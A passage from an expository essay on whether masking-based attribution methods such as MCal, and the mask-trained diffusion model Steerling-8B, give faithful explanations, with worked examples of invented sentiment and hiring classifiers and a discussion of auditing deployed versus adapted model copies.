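With MCal, the highest-scoring parts of the scan preserved more of the original prediction when the rest was missing, so sufficiency improved. Comprehensiveness also fell. Sridhar and colleagues call this measure sensitivity and treat the fall as a sign that the model is more robust, but DeYoung and colleagues count a lower value against an explanation. One would expect both changes if the model's output moved less regardless of which parts were missing, even if the ranking of the parts were no better. Comparing each explanation with random parts of the same scan, as *ICE* does with words, would distinguish a better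 ranking from a less responsive model.

For text, Sridhar and colleagues offer selected examples from GPT-4o mini. In one, the model has to choose which of four drugs fits a patient's symptoms. After calibration, LIME gave more weight to "pain" and to "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a known effect of one of the drugs, and less to "suprapubic", which describes a location. The change makes medical sense, but that is not evidence that the model used those words. They acknowledge that the examples need expert review and further tests of faithfulness.

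### When the correction hides a real loss

A more basic objection to MCal is that its map is trained to reproduce the prediction for the full text even when the decisive words are missing. If it succeeds, removing those words will seem to make no difference, so they will get low attributions.

The map takes only the logits as input, so it cannot restore information that the logits don't contain. Suppose half the film reviews in a set are positive, and each positive review contains one word of praise. An auditor masks half of the words at random, which hides the praise in half of the positive reviews. The table gives the probability of "positive" before and after applying the best possible map to two invented classifiers.

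| Masked review | Share of reviews | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, praise visible | 25% | 0.88 → 1.00 | 0.88 → 1.00 |
| Positive, praise masked | 25% | 0.12 → 0.33 | 0.27 → 1.00 |
| Negative | 50% | 0.12 → 0.33 | 0.05 → 0.00 |

The first classifier responds only to praise. Once the praise is masked, a positive review gets the same logit as a negative one, so the map gives both the same output. That output is 0.33, because a third of the reviews with that logit were originally positive. Masking the word of praise lowered the output by 0.76 before the correction and lowers it by 0.67 afterwards, so the objection has little force for this classifier.

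The second classifier also uses weak evidence from other words. It still labels a positive review negative when the praise is masked, but with less confidence than it has when a review really is negative. That difference is enough for the map to separate the two groups perfectly. With the map, the effect of hiding the praise falls from 0.61 to almost nothing, even though hiding it would change the classifier's answer without the map.

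The bias formula is misleading in both cases. Each classifier labels 50% of the full reviews positive and 25% of the masked ones, a bias of 0.13 nats. The map leaves this bias unchanged in the first classifier, but in the second it eliminates both the bias and the attribution.

The second result would be right if the drop came from the mask token itself. The second classifier's logits for the three groups are 2, −1 and −3. If the mask had lowered each by 2, the correct values would be 4, 1 and −1, and the classifier would have labeled the middle group positive. The auditor fits the map to the same numbers either way, so they cannot tell from the fit which explanation is true.

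An auditor could plant a cue by training a classifier to rely on an invented word, as Bastings and colleagues did, and then check whether that word still ranks first in the attributions after calibration. Sridhar and colleagues report no such test.

### A language model that learns from masks throughout

In principle, Steerling-8B, the model presented in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, needs no added correction. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. Guide Labs divided each training text into blocks and masked a different, randomly chosen share of the tokens in each. Replacing a word with a mask therefore gives the model the kind of text it was trained on. It was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens and then on another 150 billion. Andreas Madsen, who had developed masking for fine-tuning, was among the contributors.

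Guide Labs scores the words of a prompt using integrated gradients, with the mask embedding as the baseline. The model was trained on the two ends of the path from the mask to the real word, but not on the blended embeddings in between. The paper nonetheless describes the path as passing through states that the model was trained on. The mask is a better baseline than zeros or padding, but the method still relies on gradients at these blended embeddings.

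The paper defines input attribution as leave-one-out, in which a word's score is the change in the output when a mask replaces that word. This definition would avoid the blends. Its scores can differ a lot from those of integrated gradients when one word's effect depends on another, as with "not" and "bad".

The model's four interpretability metrics don't test these scores either. They all concern the concepts that the model uses internally, such as whether it detects the right ones and how much of its output passes through them. None measures whether masking a high-scoring word in a prompt changes the output more than masking a random word, or by the predicted amount. Training with masks prepares the model for the altered inputs, but the paper's own definition of faithfulness also requires accurate predictions of how the output changes.

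A model trained with a mask also learns that some word belongs in the masked position, and it can use the context to work out which. In "Maria led the sales team, and she doubled its revenue", masking "she" may change the output little because the model can infer the pronoun from the name. Conditional replacement dilutes attribution in the same way, although with a learned mask the inference at least comes from the audited model and not from a separate filler.

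Only the developer can choose this remedy, because it has to be part of training from the beginning. Later fine-tuning on full prompts only could also undo it by making masks unfamiliar to the model again, as happens with BERT.

### The deployed model or an adapted one

Any change to the model can make it unclear which model the audit describes. Hase and colleagues criticise an earlier method, EVAL-X, because it judges explanations with a separate model, and the results may not apply to the model that does the task. Madsen and colleagues object to retraining tests for the same reason. They instead train the model to handle missing words before anyone uses it, then audit that same model.

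This works if the developer agrees to it. An outside auditor usually receives a finished model and can adapt only a copy, as F-Fidelity does. Sridhar and colleagues describe the model corrected by MCal as the one that is deployed, but an auditor could also apply MCal's map only while computing attributions, in which case the scores would explain outputs that users never receive.

The argument for adapting a copy of the model is that the deployed model does not normally process masked text either. A hiring model, for example, receives ordinary CVs. If Hase and colleagues are right, the unaltered model's response to mask tokens partly reflects chance features of its training.

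The argument against this training is that it can change what the model relies on. Suppose a hiring model penalises "she" and ignores first names, because the pronoun made them redundant during training. It gives the sentence about Maria a score of 0.60, and would give 0.65 with the pronoun masked. The auditor trains a copy on texts with words missing at random, using the original labels, which disfavour women. When the pronoun is missing, the name is the best remaining clue to the label, so the copy learns to use it. The copy gives 0.60 with or without the pronoun, and the attribution of "she" rises from −0.05 to zero. The training has removed an artifact of masking, but it has also created a reliance on names that the original model did not have.

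Similar accuracy on full texts does not rule this out. The risk is lower with MCal because it cannot learn to use new words, though it can give more weight to weak evidence already in the logits.

Who adapts the model also matters. Frye and colleagues showed that a developer can train a model to look unbiased on unrealistic inputs while its predictions on real ones barely change. A developer who trains a model to handle masks could likewise teach it not to react when an identity word is masked. An auditor who adapts a copy independently avoids this problem but has to show that the copy still behaves like the original.

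Ordinary sentences can provide that check because they have no missing words. Changing "Maria" to "Mark" in "Maria led the sales team", which has no pronoun, would raise the adapted copy's score but leave the original hiring model's score unchanged. The auditor would then know that the copy's attributions do not describe the model in use.
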